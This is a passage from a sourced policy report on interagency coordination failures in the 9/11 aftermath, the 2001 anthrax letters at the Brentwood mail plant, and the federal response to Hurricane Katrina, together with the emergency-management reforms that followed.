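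The Commission's staff uncovered this from tapes and logs. Arnold, who had said the Langley fighters were responding to United 93, told the 2004 hearing "I was wrong". In *Results of OIG Investigation of 9/11 Commission Staff Referral*, Zinser (2006), the Transportation Department's acting inspector general, later traced the 9:24 error to an FAA executive who had misread the sector's log and not checked the aircraft's tail number. He found no evidence that FAA officials had knowingly lied, but he criticised two executives for leaving another error uncorrected. The FAA had told the Commission that its Air Force liaison joined the agency's conference call immediately after the first crash, but she actually joined after the Pentagon was struck.

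The agencies drew up their first timelines within a week of the attacks, while much of the government was trying to prevent another one. Haste may explain the original mistakes, but not why they went uncorrected until 2003.

The most important reform was the Domestic Events Network, a telephone line that the FAA keeps open at all times. Controllers use it to report suspicious aircraft directly, and NORAD and other agencies hear the reports at once. By 2004 NORAD had also linked almost 100 more radars to its command centres. Eberhart said NORAD could now launch fighters without waiting for the FAA to ask. He estimated that under the new arrangements the military would have had at least 17 minutes' notice of American 11, but that estimate depended on the FAA reporting the hijacking as soon as it knew.

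In 2006, Zinser found that four of the five earlier FAA procedures for notifying the military were still in force alongside the new one. He recommended removing any that conflicted with it or duplicated it.

The new line could also spread mistakes. In June 2004, the governor of Kentucky flew to Washington for President Reagan's funeral in an aircraft with a broken transponder. The FAA let it into restricted airspace, wrongly reported over the network that the transponder was sending a signal, and then failed to recognise the aircraft on radar. These errors contributed to the evacuation of the Capitol. The FAA later required a working transponder on every aircraft entering that airspace and retrained its controllers to use the network.

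## The 2001 anthrax letters: the FBI and the CDC

A week after the September 11 attacks, someone began mailing letters from New Jersey that contained anthrax spores, a dormant form of the bacterium that causes the disease. People who breathe in the spores can develop inhalation anthrax, which killed about three quarters of the Americans who caught it in the 20th century. Spores that enter through broken skin cause a milder form that doctors can easily treat.

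The letters infected 22 people, 11 with inhalational anthrax and 11 with cutaneous anthrax, and five of them died. About 32,000 people started taking antibiotics as a precaution, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011). The FBI had to find the sender, while the CDC had to work out who else was in danger, and both needed to know what was in the envelopes.

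### From Florida to Brentwood

Investigators recovered four letters. Two had a postmark of September 18 and went to the NBC news anchor Tom Brokaw and the New York Post. The other two, from October 9, went to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Another letter probably reached American Media, a publisher in Florida, but nobody found it. The crisis then moved from Florida to Brentwood, the plant in Washington that sorted mail for Congress:

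- **October 4:** Health officials announce that Robert Stevens, a photo editor at American Media, has inhalation anthrax. He dies the next day.
- **October 12:** The FBI recovers the Brokaw letter, and New York City confirms a case of skin anthrax at NBC. The Daschle letter passes through Brentwood unopened.
- **October 15:** An aide opens the Daschle letter in the Hart Senate Office Building. People nearby receive antibiotics that day, and the building closes the next.
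- **October 18:** The CDC confirms skin anthrax in a New Jersey letter carrier. The Postal Service closes the Trenton sorting plant but keeps Brentwood open.
- **October 19:** A hospital tells the CDC that a Brentwood worker may have inhalation anthrax.
- **October 21:** The CDC confirms that diagnosis, and the Postal Service closes Brentwood's sorting floor. Another worker, Thomas Morris, dies the same day. Joseph Curseen, a colleague, dies on October 22.

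About 2,500 people worked at Brentwood, and four of them caught inhalation anthrax. The plant had stayed open for six days after the Daschle letter revealed the danger on Capitol Hill.

### Why both agencies had a claim

Using a disease as a weapon is a federal crime, and PDD-39 had put the FBI in charge of investigating terrorism. The CDC was responsible for tracking anthrax nationwide, and its parent department had chosen it to lead the federal public health response. State and city health departments, which normally lead the response to a local outbreak, had also asked for the CDC's help.

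FEMA was supposed to manage the consequences of a terrorist attack, but the only role GAO's 2003 review describes for it in the 2001 response was helping to set up and run a support team for the White House's Office of Homeland Security, created on October 8. In its comments on GAO's *U.S. Postal Service* (2004), the most detailed account of what happened at Brentwood, the CDC complained of "very confusing" lines of authority and said that nobody had assigned any agency to coordinate the whole response.

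The FBI and the CDC also had different standards of proof. *Collaboration between Public Health and Law Enforcement* (2002), by Butler, Cohen and colleagues at the CDC and the FBI, compares epidemiological and criminal investigations. Epidemiologists, who study how diseases spread, interview patients, form a hypothesis about the source and test it, with the goal of stopping people from getting ill. Other scientists judge their work. FBI agents collect evidence that has to survive a challenge in court, so they need a "chain of custody", a record of everyone who has handled each item.

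These standards can conflict even in an interview. If an agent and an epidemiologist question a witness separately, the witness may give two different accounts, and a defence lawyer can exploit the difference. If they question the witness together, the witness may hide something medically important, such as illegal drug use.

How an attack is discovered also affects which agency takes charge first. Stevens's illness might have been natural, so health officials investigated it first, although they told law enforcement early because inhalation anthrax was so rare. The Daschle letter contained a threat, so the Hart Building was a crime scene from the start.

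### Who had the powder, and who knew about it

The FBI had no laboratory equipped to handle anthrax, so it sent the letters to the Army's Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases in Maryland, which had analysed samples for the bureau since 1998. The CDC never examined the letters.

The Nation's *The Anthrax Fumble*, an opinion article, accused the FBI of excluding the CDC and blamed the deaths on a turf battle. It had some good evidence. The CDC's director, Jeffrey Koplan, had told Senator Grassley, who also held the hearing on TWA 800, that no CDC staff had gone to the Army laboratory to observe the tests. Mitchell Cohen, the CDC's liaison to the FBI on anthrax, said he had seen only photographs of the Brokaw letter.

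But the CDC was in close contact with the FBI. Butler and colleagues report that one of the CDC's senior epidemiologists worked at the FBI's offices in Washington from October 12. An FBI official told Congress that the CDC's liaison was "literally living in my space", and the liaison himself told GAO that he generally received information on time. CDC scientists also identified the strain of the bacteria grown from the letters, according to the National Research Council. Identifying the strain helped to trace the source but could not show how easily the powder would float.

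The CDC learned about the powder in stages. On October 15, its liaison joined a conference call in which an Army scientist called the spores "weaponized", a term the Army later modified. The liaison briefed his CDC colleagues in the early hours of October 16. In another call that day, according to The Nation, the Army's scientists told the FBI and the CDC that the powder was "going poof".

On October 19, the Army told the FBI that some particles were as small as one micron, a thousandth of a millimetre. Nobody from the CDC or the Postal Service was at that briefing. The CDC asked the FBI about particle size the same day. The FBI says it gave the CDC's liaison the answer on October 22, but the liaison says he received it on October 24. GAO could not establish which date was right, but Brentwood had closed before either one.

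Local officials knew less. The head of Washington's health department said he first learned from a newspaper that the anthrax was "weaponized". Health officials in one affected area told GAO that they could not get certain information from the FBI because they lacked security clearances. They thought getting details about the spores earlier might have changed their response.

The FBI had good reason to limit who saw the evidence, because the sender might have been a scientist with access to anthrax. In 2010 the Justice Department concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had worked at the Army institute that tested the letters. He had died in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. The need for secrecy does not explain why the CDC's liaison, who already worked inside the FBI, had to wait at least three days for a measurement that affected public safety.

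### The belief that sealed envelopes were safe

The CDC told the Postal Service that postal workers faced minimal risk and that it did not need to close the plants that had handled the letters. It had several reasons:

- No postal workers were known to have fallen ill after the earlier letters to Florida and New York.
- The recovered letters had arrived taped shut, which suggested that only the people who opened them were in danger.
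- Natural anthrax spores tend to clump into particles that do not float easily.
- Scientists believed that a person had to inhale thousands of spores to become ill.

This was reasonable for natural anthrax, but the October letters contained a fine, highly refined powder. The CDC also seems to have thought too little about how sorting plants handle mail. The machines squeezed about 37,000 letters an hour between belts and rollers, and workers blew the dust out with compressed air. On October 23 the FBI learned that the type of envelope used had pores up to 50 microns wide, much larger than the smallest particles of the powder.

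Health officials had warnings of their own before Brentwood closed, and the FBI had no part in their failure to share one of them. In Florida, the Palm Beach County health department began offering antibiotics to selected postal workers on October 12, three days before tests confirmed contamination at a local post office. New Jersey's state epidemiologist learned of this only a year later, from a CDC publication. He told GAO that if he had known, the state would very likely have tested the Trenton plant at once.

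The illness of the New Jersey letter carrier, confirmed on October 18, should have raised more doubt, because it suggested that spores could escape from unopened mail. The CDC saw no need to close a plant over skin anthrax because it was treatable. New Jersey officials recommended closing the Trenton plant anyway to test it. The Daschle letter had passed through both Trenton and Brentwood. Ungar and Rhodes (2003), two GAO officials, told Congress in *U.S. Postal Service* that it was unclear why the Postal Service had not taken the same precaution at both plants.

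The Postal Service arranged tests at Brentwood, although the CDC considered them unnecessary. Two quick tests on October 18 came back negative, which was falsely reassuring. That evening a contractor started collecting samples for more reliable tests, which came back positive, but the results did not arrive until October 22. Postal managers said they had also asked for medication for the workers before the closure, and that health officials told them it was unnecessary.

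The CDC's job was to act quickly on incomplete evidence, but it advised waiting for confirmation even after a hospital reported the suspected case on October 19. The next day, one of its doctors toured Brentwood without protective clothing.

### Reassurance and changing advice

The most damaging public message came from officials who agreed with one another. On October 18, the Postmaster General held a press conference inside the Brentwood mail plant with a deputy director of the FBI and the chief postal inspector. They announced a reward for catching the sender, and the Postmaster General assured workers that they were not at risk of inhalation anthrax. None of the officials wore protective equipment, and the plant's manager later cited this as a reason the building had seemed safe. Health officials afterwards advised the speakers to take antibiotics.

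Conflicting messages caused more trouble once treatment began. A Postal Service bulletin had wrongly suggested that a nasal swab could diagnose anthrax, when investigators used swabs only to find where spores had spread. The Postal Service corrected the bulletin, but news reports kept calling the swab a test for the disease. Postal workers who heard that Capitol staff were getting swabs wanted them too, and some concluded that officials cared less about postal workers' health.

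The same suspicion arose over medicines. The CDC first recommended ciprofloxacin, which Capitol staff received, and then switched to doxycycline. Doxycycline was equally effective against this strain, cost less and had a lower risk of side effects, but many postal workers thought they were getting an inferior drug. In December, as people were finishing the 60-day course, the CDC suggested they consider another 40 days. Its experts had disagreed about the right length, and it had not made that clear to the public. Only about 40% of people typically kept to the treatment, though side effects may have deterred the rest as much as the confusion did.

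The CDC was also slow to become the main source of public information about the disease. In a national poll that October, respondents rated the CDC director and the Surgeon General as more reliable sources on a bioterrorist outbreak than the other federal officials included in the poll. The agency began daily telephone briefings for reporters on October 25, four days after Brentwood closed. Some local officials told GAO that the criminal investigation restricted what they could tell the public.

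A single spokesperson could have explained the swabs and the change of drug more consistently. But the reassurance at Brentwood reflected the CDC's own advice, so putting the CDC in charge of all public statements would not have prevented it.

### Withheld information or scientific error?

The FBI's slowness to share information and a scientific error both delayed the closure of the Brentwood mail plant, but the error contributed more. The particle measurements that the FBI was slow to share dated from October 19, two days before the plant closed. The mistaken belief that sealed letters were safe had kept the plant open since October 15. The CDC also heard the word "weaponized" on October 15 and did not change its advice.

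The Army's experts had examined the powder, but they also mistakenly predicted limited spread after the FBI told them that the Daschle letter was well sealed, according to Cohen's account in The Nation.

The magazine argued that the CDC might have recognised the danger if it had seen the Brokaw letter on October 12. This is doubtful, because too little of that powder remained for anyone to measure its particles. The September powder was also granular, so studying it might have made the CDC even more confident that spores would stay in the envelope.

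The magazine's argument about the Daschle letter is stronger. CDC scientists could have checked whether the letter contaminated clean envelopes in a sorting machine, but the FBI did not test for leakage until late October. Nobody knows whether the CDC would have thought of the experiment or finished it in time.

Butler and colleagues describe a much more cooperative investigation, in which epidemiologists and agents interviewed patients together. Their article is a valuable source on that fieldwork, but they were writing about their own agencies and do not discuss the CDC's lack of access to the letters. Cohen, a co-author, was also the magazine's main CDC source. Both accounts can be true if the agencies worked well together in the field but badly over the laboratory evidence.

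GAO was more independent. Its 2003 review found that local health officials sometimes did not get information because of the criminal investigation, but also that the CDC had not been fully prepared to coordinate the federal health response. The CDC ran that response from a makeshift centre in an auditorium, and no group there was responsible for analysing all the incoming data. GAO's work did not cover the criminal investigation itself. When GAO returned to Brentwood in 2004, it found that participants had often kept no record of their decisions and that their memories were fading.

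A CDC scientist told Congress in 2002 that the agency "did not know what we did not know". The CDC also told GAO that it would probably have made different decisions if it had known more about the powder, or had better understood the information it did receive.

Earlier treatment might have saved Morris and Curseen. Antibiotics kill the bacteria but do not remove the toxins they have already released, and Morris first sought medical help on October 18. He would have had a better chance if Brentwood's workers had received antibiotics on October 15 or 16, as people on Capitol Hill did. Two days' notice from the FBI's measurements would have helped him less. It might still have helped Curseen, whom a hospital sent home on October 21 after doctors initially read his chest X-ray as normal.

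The problem was a gap between two investigations more than a fight over command. The FBI led the criminal investigation and the CDC led the public health one, but no one above them was asking what the criminal evidence meant for postal workers. Senior postal managers told GAO that it was not always clear who was responsible, and that people in early discussions often lacked the authority to make decisions. The Postal Service could have closed Brentwood itself, but it relied on health advice.

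A stronger lead agency could have given the CDC the Army's findings on October 19, but it could also have imposed the CDC's mistaken advice everywhere. Officials in Palm Beach County and New Jersey protected postal workers sooner because they were free to go further than the CDC recommended.

### Joint investigations after 2001

The FBI and the CDC had begun working together before the attacks. In 1999, the CDC, the Defense Department and state laboratories set up the Laboratory Response Network, which the FBI helped to develop. The network gave laboratories common methods for identifying dangerous organisms. Health officials could use the test results to treat patients, and prosecutors could use the same results in court. The network's laboratories tested more than 120,000 samples for anthrax in the last three months of 2001.

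In a joint criminal and epidemiological investigation, an FBI agent and an epidemiologist interview a patient together. This reduces repeated questioning and lets each notice details the other might miss. Butler and colleagues recommended making joint interviews standard, with a chance for the patient to speak privately to the health official. They also wanted the two agencies to assess suspicious outbreaks together, because sometimes only a joint inquiry can show whether anyone has committed a crime.

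After the attacks, the CDC created a permanent post for a liaison to the FBI, and the two agencies trained together. In 2003, the FBI produced a *Criminal and Epidemiological Investigation Handbook* in consultation with health officials and an Army command. It explained, for example, how interviews with a patient's colleagues could help rule out the workplace as the source of a disease. The FBI also formed a unit for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear science that year, because it had lacked the structure to oversee the complex scientific investigation in 2001.

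After the 2001 attacks, the Postal Service became willing to close facilities on weaker evidence. In November 2003, a preliminary test suggested anthrax at a Navy mail facility in Washington, and the Postal Service closed 11 of its own facilities the next day without waiting for confirmation. It was a false alarm, and all 11 had reopened within two days. The closures did little harm compared with another outbreak like the one at Brentwood, but frequent false alarms could make people less willing to respond.

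Agencies had made uneven progress in sharing information by late 2003, when they handled two incidents involving the poison ricin. In October, ricin turned up at a postal facility in South Carolina. The new Department of Homeland Security immediately took the lead, consulted the other agencies and quickly reached agreement with them. In November, a letter to the White House tested positive for ricin, but the Secret Service waited two days before telling the FBI and the Postal Service. Postal managers said that with an earlier warning they would have monitored their workers' health.

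These procedures improved cooperation but gave neither agency authority over the other, and the 2003 directive HSPD-5 did not change that. A joint investigation therefore still depends on whether the FBI will share evidence before a trial and whether health officials will act before they have proof.

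## Hurricane Katrina: Homeland Security, FEMA and the military

Hurricane Katrina came ashore in Louisiana on the morning of August 29, 2005, and the levees protecting New Orleans failed the same day. More than 1,500 people died, and tens of thousands along the Gulf Coast lacked basic essentials for almost a week, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina* (2006). Unlike the investigators of TWA 800, officials knew what kind of event they faced, and forecasters had given them more than two days' warning. But only months earlier, the government had changed its rules on who led a disaster response, and many of the people involved did not understand the new ones.

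### The National Response Plan

The Department of Homeland Security released the National Response Plan in January 2005, and by mid-April it had replaced the older federal plans. It ran to more than 400 pages. FEMA had led the federal response under the previous plan, but the new one gave that role to the department as a whole. As *A Failure of Initiative*, the House select committee's report, points out, this put another layer of management between the president and FEMA. Four important decisions now belonged to the Homeland Security Secretary:

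- declaring an "Incident of National Significance";
- convening the Interagency Incident Management Group, a panel of senior officials from the main agencies who would look several days ahead;
- naming a Principal Federal Official (PFO);
- invoking the Catastrophic Incident Annex, which told agencies to send help without waiting for states to ask.

The plan placed the PFO alongside the Federal Coordinating Officer (FCO), who had previously led the federal response on the ground. The two jobs overlapped but carried quite different legal powers.

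| | FCO | PFO |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Stafford Act | National Response Plan only |
| Chosen by | The President | The Homeland Security Secretary |
| Area in Katrina | One state | The whole disaster |
| Role | Assess needs and coordinate relief | Represent the Secretary and coordinate the overall federal effort |
| Power to commit federal disaster funds | Yes | No |
| Power to command the other official | No | No |

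The FCO could also assign tasks to other agencies on the president's behalf, but could not command them. The Defense Department treated an assignment from FEMA as a request it could refuse.

Before Katrina, the Department of Homeland Security tested the National Response Plan in only one large exercise, a simulated terrorist attack in April 2005. According to the Senate committee's chapter *Failures in National Response Plan*, the exercise revealed confusion about the Principal Federal Official (PFO) and the Federal Coordinating Officer (FCO), and the department did little to correct it.

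### From the first declaration to Brown's removal

On Saturday, August 27, President Bush declared an emergency in parts of Louisiana. The declaration automatically made Katrina an Incident of National Significance under the National Response Plan. The House committee thought Michael Chertoff, the Homeland Security Secretary, should have named a Principal Federal Official and convened the interagency group that day. White House officials were pressing his department to convene the group that weekend, but he did neither until Tuesday.

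Meanwhile, FEMA director Michael Brown was dealing directly with the White House. He said he had warned Bush on Saturday that Katrina could be "the big one". On Sunday, Bush joined a video conference in which the director of the National Hurricane Center called water coming over the levees a very grave concern. In *Additional Views*, six Democratic members of the Senate committee, including Lieberman and Levin, point out that neither Bush nor his staff asked any questions.

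The storm made landfall on Monday at 6:10 a.m. Early that evening Marty Bahamonde, a FEMA public affairs official, flew over New Orleans in a Coast Guard helicopter and saw that about 80% of the city was under water. He phoned Brown, who thanked him and said he would call the White House. In *Hurricane Katrina*, the Senate committee accuses Brown of deliberately keeping key information from his superiors at Homeland Security. Brown told the New York Times that he had spoken to Chertoff as well as the White House that evening.

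Bypassing Chertoff broke the chain of responsibility, but it does not fully explain the government's slow reaction. Bahamonde's account also reached the department's operations centre, which put it in a report at 10:30 p.m. and sent the report to the White House shortly after midnight. White House officials doubted the account, partly because an earlier report from the Army Corps of Engineers had not confirmed a breach. They did not consider the breach confirmed until about 6:30 on Tuesday morning.

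On Tuesday, August 30, about 36 hours after landfall, Chertoff issued a memorandum that named Brown as principal federal official (PFO) and declared an Incident of National Significance, although Katrina had already been one for three days. Brown had not taken the training that the plan required, and he remained director of FEMA although a PFO was supposed to give up other duties. Chertoff later called Brown his "battlefield commander", although a PFO did not have command authority.

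A Knight Ridder report in the Sun Journal (2005) used federal documents to show that Chertoff, not Brown, had the authority to order agencies into action during the first 36 hours. The report was right about Chertoff, but it implied that Brown gained similar authority when he became principal federal official (PFO), when in fact he gained mainly a title.

Brown said he asked the White House that Tuesday to take over the response. Ken Rapuano, the deputy homeland security adviser, said he knew of no such request. Brown later complained that Chertoff had "hamstrung" him by confining him to Baton Rouge, while Chertoff said he would have acted differently if he had known about Brown's "agenda", according to SecurityInfoWatch.

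On September 9, Chertoff replaced Brown as PFO with Vice Admiral Thad Allen, the Coast Guard's chief of staff. Brown resigned from FEMA a few days later. The change worsened the conflict between the PFO and the FCO. Brown had largely left operations to William Lokey, the FCO in Louisiana, but Allen began directing them himself from New Orleans, apart from the joint office where Lokey worked with the state. Jeff Smith, Louisiana's coordinating officer, told the House committee that there were "literally three separate Federal commands", under Lokey, Allen and the general in charge of the active-duty troops.

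Allen still could not commit federal money. Later in September the government solved this by also making him FCO for Louisiana, Mississippi and Alabama. Combining the posts removed the ambiguity, but the plan had not provided for it, and it demoted three FCOs to deputies. Bill Carwile, who had built a good working relationship with Mississippi's officials, objected that Allen had paid no attention to the state until then. He left, and the House committee blamed the department's confused decisions for the loss of one of FEMA's most respected officers.

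### The annex that Chertoff did not invoke

In an ordinary disaster, states say what they need and federal agencies supply it, which emergency managers call a "pull" system. The Catastrophic Incident Annex provided for a "push" system because a catastrophe might leave local officials unable to find out what they needed. Agencies would send people and supplies towards the disaster at once and tell the state they were coming.

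Chertoff never invoked the annex. His department later argued that it was meant for events with little or no notice, whereas Katrina had been forecast, which left time to consult the states. The annex contained no such limit, and a draft schedule for carrying it out mentioned hurricanes. David Walker, the head of GAO, told senators that doing less about a known disaster than about a surprise "just defies common sense". It is unclear whether Chertoff deliberately decided against invoking the annex. His chief of staff and the FEMA official in charge of catastrophic planning both said they were unaware of any discussion of it before landfall.

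The annex also lacked a supplement that was supposed to list, hour by hour, what each agency would send. The supplement was almost complete by late 2004, but the Defense Department withheld its approval because of a disagreement over who would pay for some medical care. The four departments involved signed the necessary agreement around September 6, eight days after landfall. Because the agencies had not settled a minor dispute beforehand, the government lacked a potentially useful tool when the hurricane hit.

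Federal officials in the field began pushing supplies anyway. Carwile accepted food, water and search teams from Florida on the understanding that the paperwork would follow. Lokey's staff hired more than 100 ambulances and sent food by helicopter to stranded people, although the state had requested neither. But other FEMA officials were waiting for written requests and ignored those that local officials made on conference calls. The House committee thought that invoking the annex might have prevented this.

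It probably would have saved the most time in the first two days. The first federal official to order buses was Phil Parr of FEMA, who was at the Superdome, the stadium where thousands of people had taken refuge. He ordered them on Tuesday, when he saw the water approaching, but large numbers did not arrive until Thursday. An earlier push might have brought them sooner. But the annex gave officials no new legal powers, and the Senate committee doubted that even the finished supplement would have been enough, because it mainly sped up delivery of resources that agencies had already identified.

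### The National Guard and the active-duty troops

American governors command their states' National Guard units unless the president calls them into federal service, whereas active-duty troops always answer to the president. Guard troops under a governor can enforce the law, but the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally forbids active-duty soldiers to do police work. The president can lift that restriction by invoking the Insurrection Act, which also allows him to take control of the Guard.

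Lieutenant General Russel Honoré commanded the active-duty troops, and Major General Bennett Landreneau led Louisiana's Guard under Governor Kathleen Blanco. A state that wanted federal troops was supposed to ask FEMA, whose federal coordinating officer would pass the request to a defense coordinating officer. Louisiana also asked the National Guard Bureau in the Pentagon, Honoré himself, and other states through a mutual-aid compact. The Senate committee's chapter *Military Operations* describes little coordination among these four routes. Blanco also appealed to President Bush. She wanted 40,000 troops but, according to Landreneau, never specified whether they should be Guard or active duty.

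Honoré's arrival added to the misunderstanding. He reached the Superdome on August 31 with only a small staff, ahead of his forces, to see what was needed. State and FEMA officials assumed thousands of soldiers were close behind him. He thought the rescue needed helicopters and buses more than ground troops, and he knew the Guard was already coming in large numbers. The Guard's strength in Louisiana rose from about 6,000 on August 30 to 17,400 on September 3 and more than 30,000 on September 8. On September 1 he advised his headquarters to "push back" against Blanco's request.

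Bush met Blanco aboard Air Force One in New Orleans on Friday, September 2, and raised the idea of putting the Guard under federal command. She refused. At 11:32 that night the White House faxed her a different proposal, with a letter ready for her to sign. It would make Honoré a "dual-hat" commander, reporting to Blanco when he commanded the Guard and to Bush when he commanded active-duty troops.

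The Pentagon had used dual-hat commanders before, including at both party conventions in 2004. But those were Guard officers who temporarily took on federal duties, whereas Honoré was an active-duty general. Under the proposal, federal orders would also prevail if they conflicted with state orders, so Blanco would have kept formal authority over her troops but lost the final say. The head of the National Guard Bureau, Lieutenant General Steven Blum, had advised her on Thursday that she did not need to give up control to get more federal help, and that giving it up would limit the Guard's police work. Blanco rejected the proposal at 8:56 on Saturday morning. About two hours later, Bush announced that he was sending 7,200 active-duty troops under the existing arrangement.

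The House committee's report, *A Failure of Initiative*, says that Blanco's refusal to accept a single command delayed these troops. The White House and Blanco's office both denied this. General Richard Myers, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the House view some support when he told senators that the military needed to settle the command structure before deploying a large force. The Senate committee made no finding on the question because the White House would not let it interview staff and Pentagon officials refused to discuss their conversations with those staff.

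Even if the argument caused a day's delay, a single commander might not have achieved much more. The troops arrived after the main evacuations and never had to enforce the law. Admiral Timothy Keating, who headed the military command for North America, said on September 5 that taking control of the Guard would have brought no advantage. Paul McHale, an assistant defense secretary who had recommended the dual-hat plan, later said he was glad it had not been adopted, because one officer would have had to answer to both a president and a governor who disagreed.

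The evacuation of the Superdome is a better example of harm from unclear command, though officials disputed the details. Parr and the Louisiana Guard worked overnight on a plan to fly everyone out by helicopter, and had it ready by Wednesday morning. Parr estimated that the airlift would take 30 hours. He said that Landreneau then told the Guard to stop planning because Honoré was taking over, and that this delayed the evacuation by 24 hours. The Senate committee concluded that Parr had misunderstood Honoré's role. A Guard general at the stadium said that Landreneau had told him to keep the mission until somebody relieved him, and that nobody ever did. On Wednesday evening, Blanco asked Honoré to coordinate the evacuation of the city. The 24-hour delay is only Parr's estimate, but the accounts show that people at the stadium disagreed about who was running the operation.

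### The Coast Guard

The Coast Guard, which also belonged to the Department of Homeland Security, rescued more than 33,000 of the roughly 60,000 people whom government agencies saved. It had moved its boats and aircraft out of the storm's path and sent them in as soon as conditions allowed. By Monday evening, nine Coast Guard helicopters were working over New Orleans, while senior officials in Washington still did not know that the city was flooding.

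The National Response Plan gave the Coast Guard only a supporting role in water rescue, and the plan's section on search and rescue mostly concerned collapsed buildings. But federal law allows the Coast Guard to help people in danger wherever its crews can be effective, so its commanders did not need a request from a governor or an assignment from FEMA. They also had their own aircraft and trained crews. Like the FAA managers who ordered planes to land on September 11, they were doing their everyday work on a much larger scale.

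Their independence caused problems. Scott Wells, Lokey's deputy, complained that senior Coast Guard officers refused to plan joint rescues with FEMA and the state. Crews from different agencies took people to high ground without arranging for anyone to collect them, and some survivors waited there for days without food or water. The Coast Guard also flew survivors from Mississippi to Alabama hospitals that were already full. Captain Bruce Jones, who ran its air operations, answered that it had coordinated well enough with the National Guard's helicopters and that two separate commands were a good way to divide the work.

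Both men had a point. One crew can pull somebody off a roof without help, and more people would have died if crews had waited for a unified command. Feeding and sheltering 60,000 people afterwards required several agencies to act together. The Coast Guard's example supports giving agencies standing authority for urgent tasks they can complete themselves, but it does not show that a response can succeed without a lead agency.

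The Coast Guard was no better than FEMA at getting news to Washington. Its crews had seen the flooding, but officers took Bahamonde on a flight partly because they thought he could reach the White House faster than their own chain of command could. It is unclear whether the crews' other observations reached the department's operations centre that night.

### Where the investigations placed the blame

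GAO's preliminary findings, in February 2006, emphasised the lack of a single leader. GAO wanted one person, directly responsible to the president, to coordinate the federal response to any major catastrophe, according to PBS News Hour's *Report Finds Federal Leadership Lacking in Wake of Katrina* (2006). The Los Angeles Times' *Report Blames Katrina Response on Chertoff* says GAO put the main blame on Chertoff, partly for failing to name such a person. A spokesman for his department called GAO's work premature, unprofessional and full of mistakes.

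The House committee also criticised Chertoff, but mainly for making the decisions the plan assigned to him late, badly or not at all. It thought Bush had lacked advice from an experienced disaster manager and should have become involved earlier, since only a president could quickly get large departments to work together. The Senate committee agreed about Chertoff and was harsher about Brown, whom it called insubordinate and unqualified. It credited Bush with eventually using the government's full resources, but Lieberman and colleagues blamed him for a failure of leadership.

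In briefings to the House committee, Rapuano said on the White House's behalf that White House staff did not run operations, and that confirming the levee breach sooner would not have changed anything because rescuers were already working at full capacity. The committee disagreed. Water stops spilling over a levee when the storm surge falls, but it keeps pouring through a breach until the water in the city is level with the lake. With earlier confirmation, officials could have started looking for buses on Monday night.

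GAO's remedy would have dealt with only part of the problem. Chertoff was already the designated leader, reported to the president and had the authority to act, but he used it late. Another appointee with experience and direct access to Bush might have done better, but could also have added a fourth federal command in Louisiana. In 2006 Congress instead strengthened FEMA within the Department of Homeland Security.

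### Unclear command, lost communications and missing supplies

Mississippi and Louisiana had the same federal plan, so comparing them helps separate the effects of unclear command from those of other failures. In Mississippi, Carwile and the state's emergency director, Robert Latham, had a unified command working after two or three days of chaos. They had begun making decisions together before the storm, and many local responders had trained in incident command. In Louisiana, federal and state officials did not set joint priorities until September 11 or produce a joint action plan until September 14. The state had fewer than 50 emergency staff, and after landfall it brought in consultants to teach them the incident command system.

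The PFO's confusing role cannot explain that difference, because it applied to both states. Training and personal relationships probably mattered more, as did the flooding of New Orleans, which gave Louisiana a much harder task and destroyed many of the local offices that a unified command would have needed.

Lost communications also hampered the response, and clearer rules about who was in charge would not have restored them. Louisiana's emergency centre held regular conference calls with the parishes, the state's equivalent of counties. The calls stopped during landfall on August 29 and did not resume until September 9. Lokey in Baton Rouge could not speak directly to Parr in New Orleans, and FEMA's mobile command vehicle was too large to get into the flooded city.

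A better command structure would not have supplied boats. The New Orleans fire department had none when the storm arrived, and the police had five. FEMA had lacked more than 15% of its staff for over a year. Mississippi provides the strongest evidence that shortages could hurt people even under a good command. By September 2 the state urgently needed food and water, partly because trucks bound for it had gone to Louisiana. Military planners flew in about 50,000 cases of ready-to-eat meals that weekend, which ended the crisis.

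Unclear command did the most harm when one agency needed something from another. The plan put the Justice Department and Homeland Security jointly in charge of public safety without dividing the work, which delayed the arrival of federal police officers. FEMA and the Department of Health and Human Services barely coordinated the deployment of emergency medical teams. Brown wanted the military to take a larger part in delivering supplies by early Wednesday at the latest, and he said he told the White House so. The Senate committee found no evidence that anyone at FEMA asked the Pentagon for this help until Thursday. The first Pentagon official to hear the request replied that one cabinet secretary would have to call the other. The defense secretary approved the request on Friday.

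## Emergency management reform after Katrina

After Katrina, Congress made it clearer who leads the federal response on the ground, but it left FEMA's administrator under the Homeland Security Secretary. By April 2006, members had introduced nine bills to reorganise emergency management, seven of which would have made FEMA independent again, as it had been before 2003 (Congressional Research Service, 2006). The Senate committee that investigated Katrina instead wanted a stronger agency inside the Department of Homeland Security. The Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act, which became law that October, largely followed the committee's approach.

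### The 2006 Act

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Emergency Management Policy Changes After Hurricane Katrina* describes three changes that affected who leads:

- The administrator became the principal adviser on emergency management to the president as well as to the Secretary. During a disaster, the president can also give the administrator a seat in the cabinet.
- FEMA became a "distinct entity" within the department, like the Coast Guard. The Secretary may not substantially reduce its functions or its capability to perform them, and may not move most of its assets elsewhere.
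- The administrator must have a demonstrated ability in emergency management and homeland security, and at least five years of executive experience. The law had previously set no qualifications.

The act also returned to FEMA most of the preparedness work that Chertoff had moved out of the agency in 2005. The offices responsible for cybersecurity and infrastructure protection, the forerunners of CISA, stayed separate. Congress addressed the "push" problem in Katrina by allowing the president to send urgent help without waiting for a state to ask.

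The Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006 let the FEMA administrator advise the president directly, but the administrator still reported to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who remained the principal federal official for domestic incidents under HSPD-5. If the two disagreed during a disaster, the Secretary's decision would stand unless the president intervened. The act also did not specify how closely a Secretary could supervise FEMA's spending, which caused problems in 2025.

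### The National Response Framework

In January 2008 the Department of Homeland Security replaced the National Response Plan with the National Response Framework. The new document was much shorter and dropped the declaration of an "Incident of National Significance". The framework was always in force, so agencies could use as much of it as an incident required without waiting for the Secretary to activate it.

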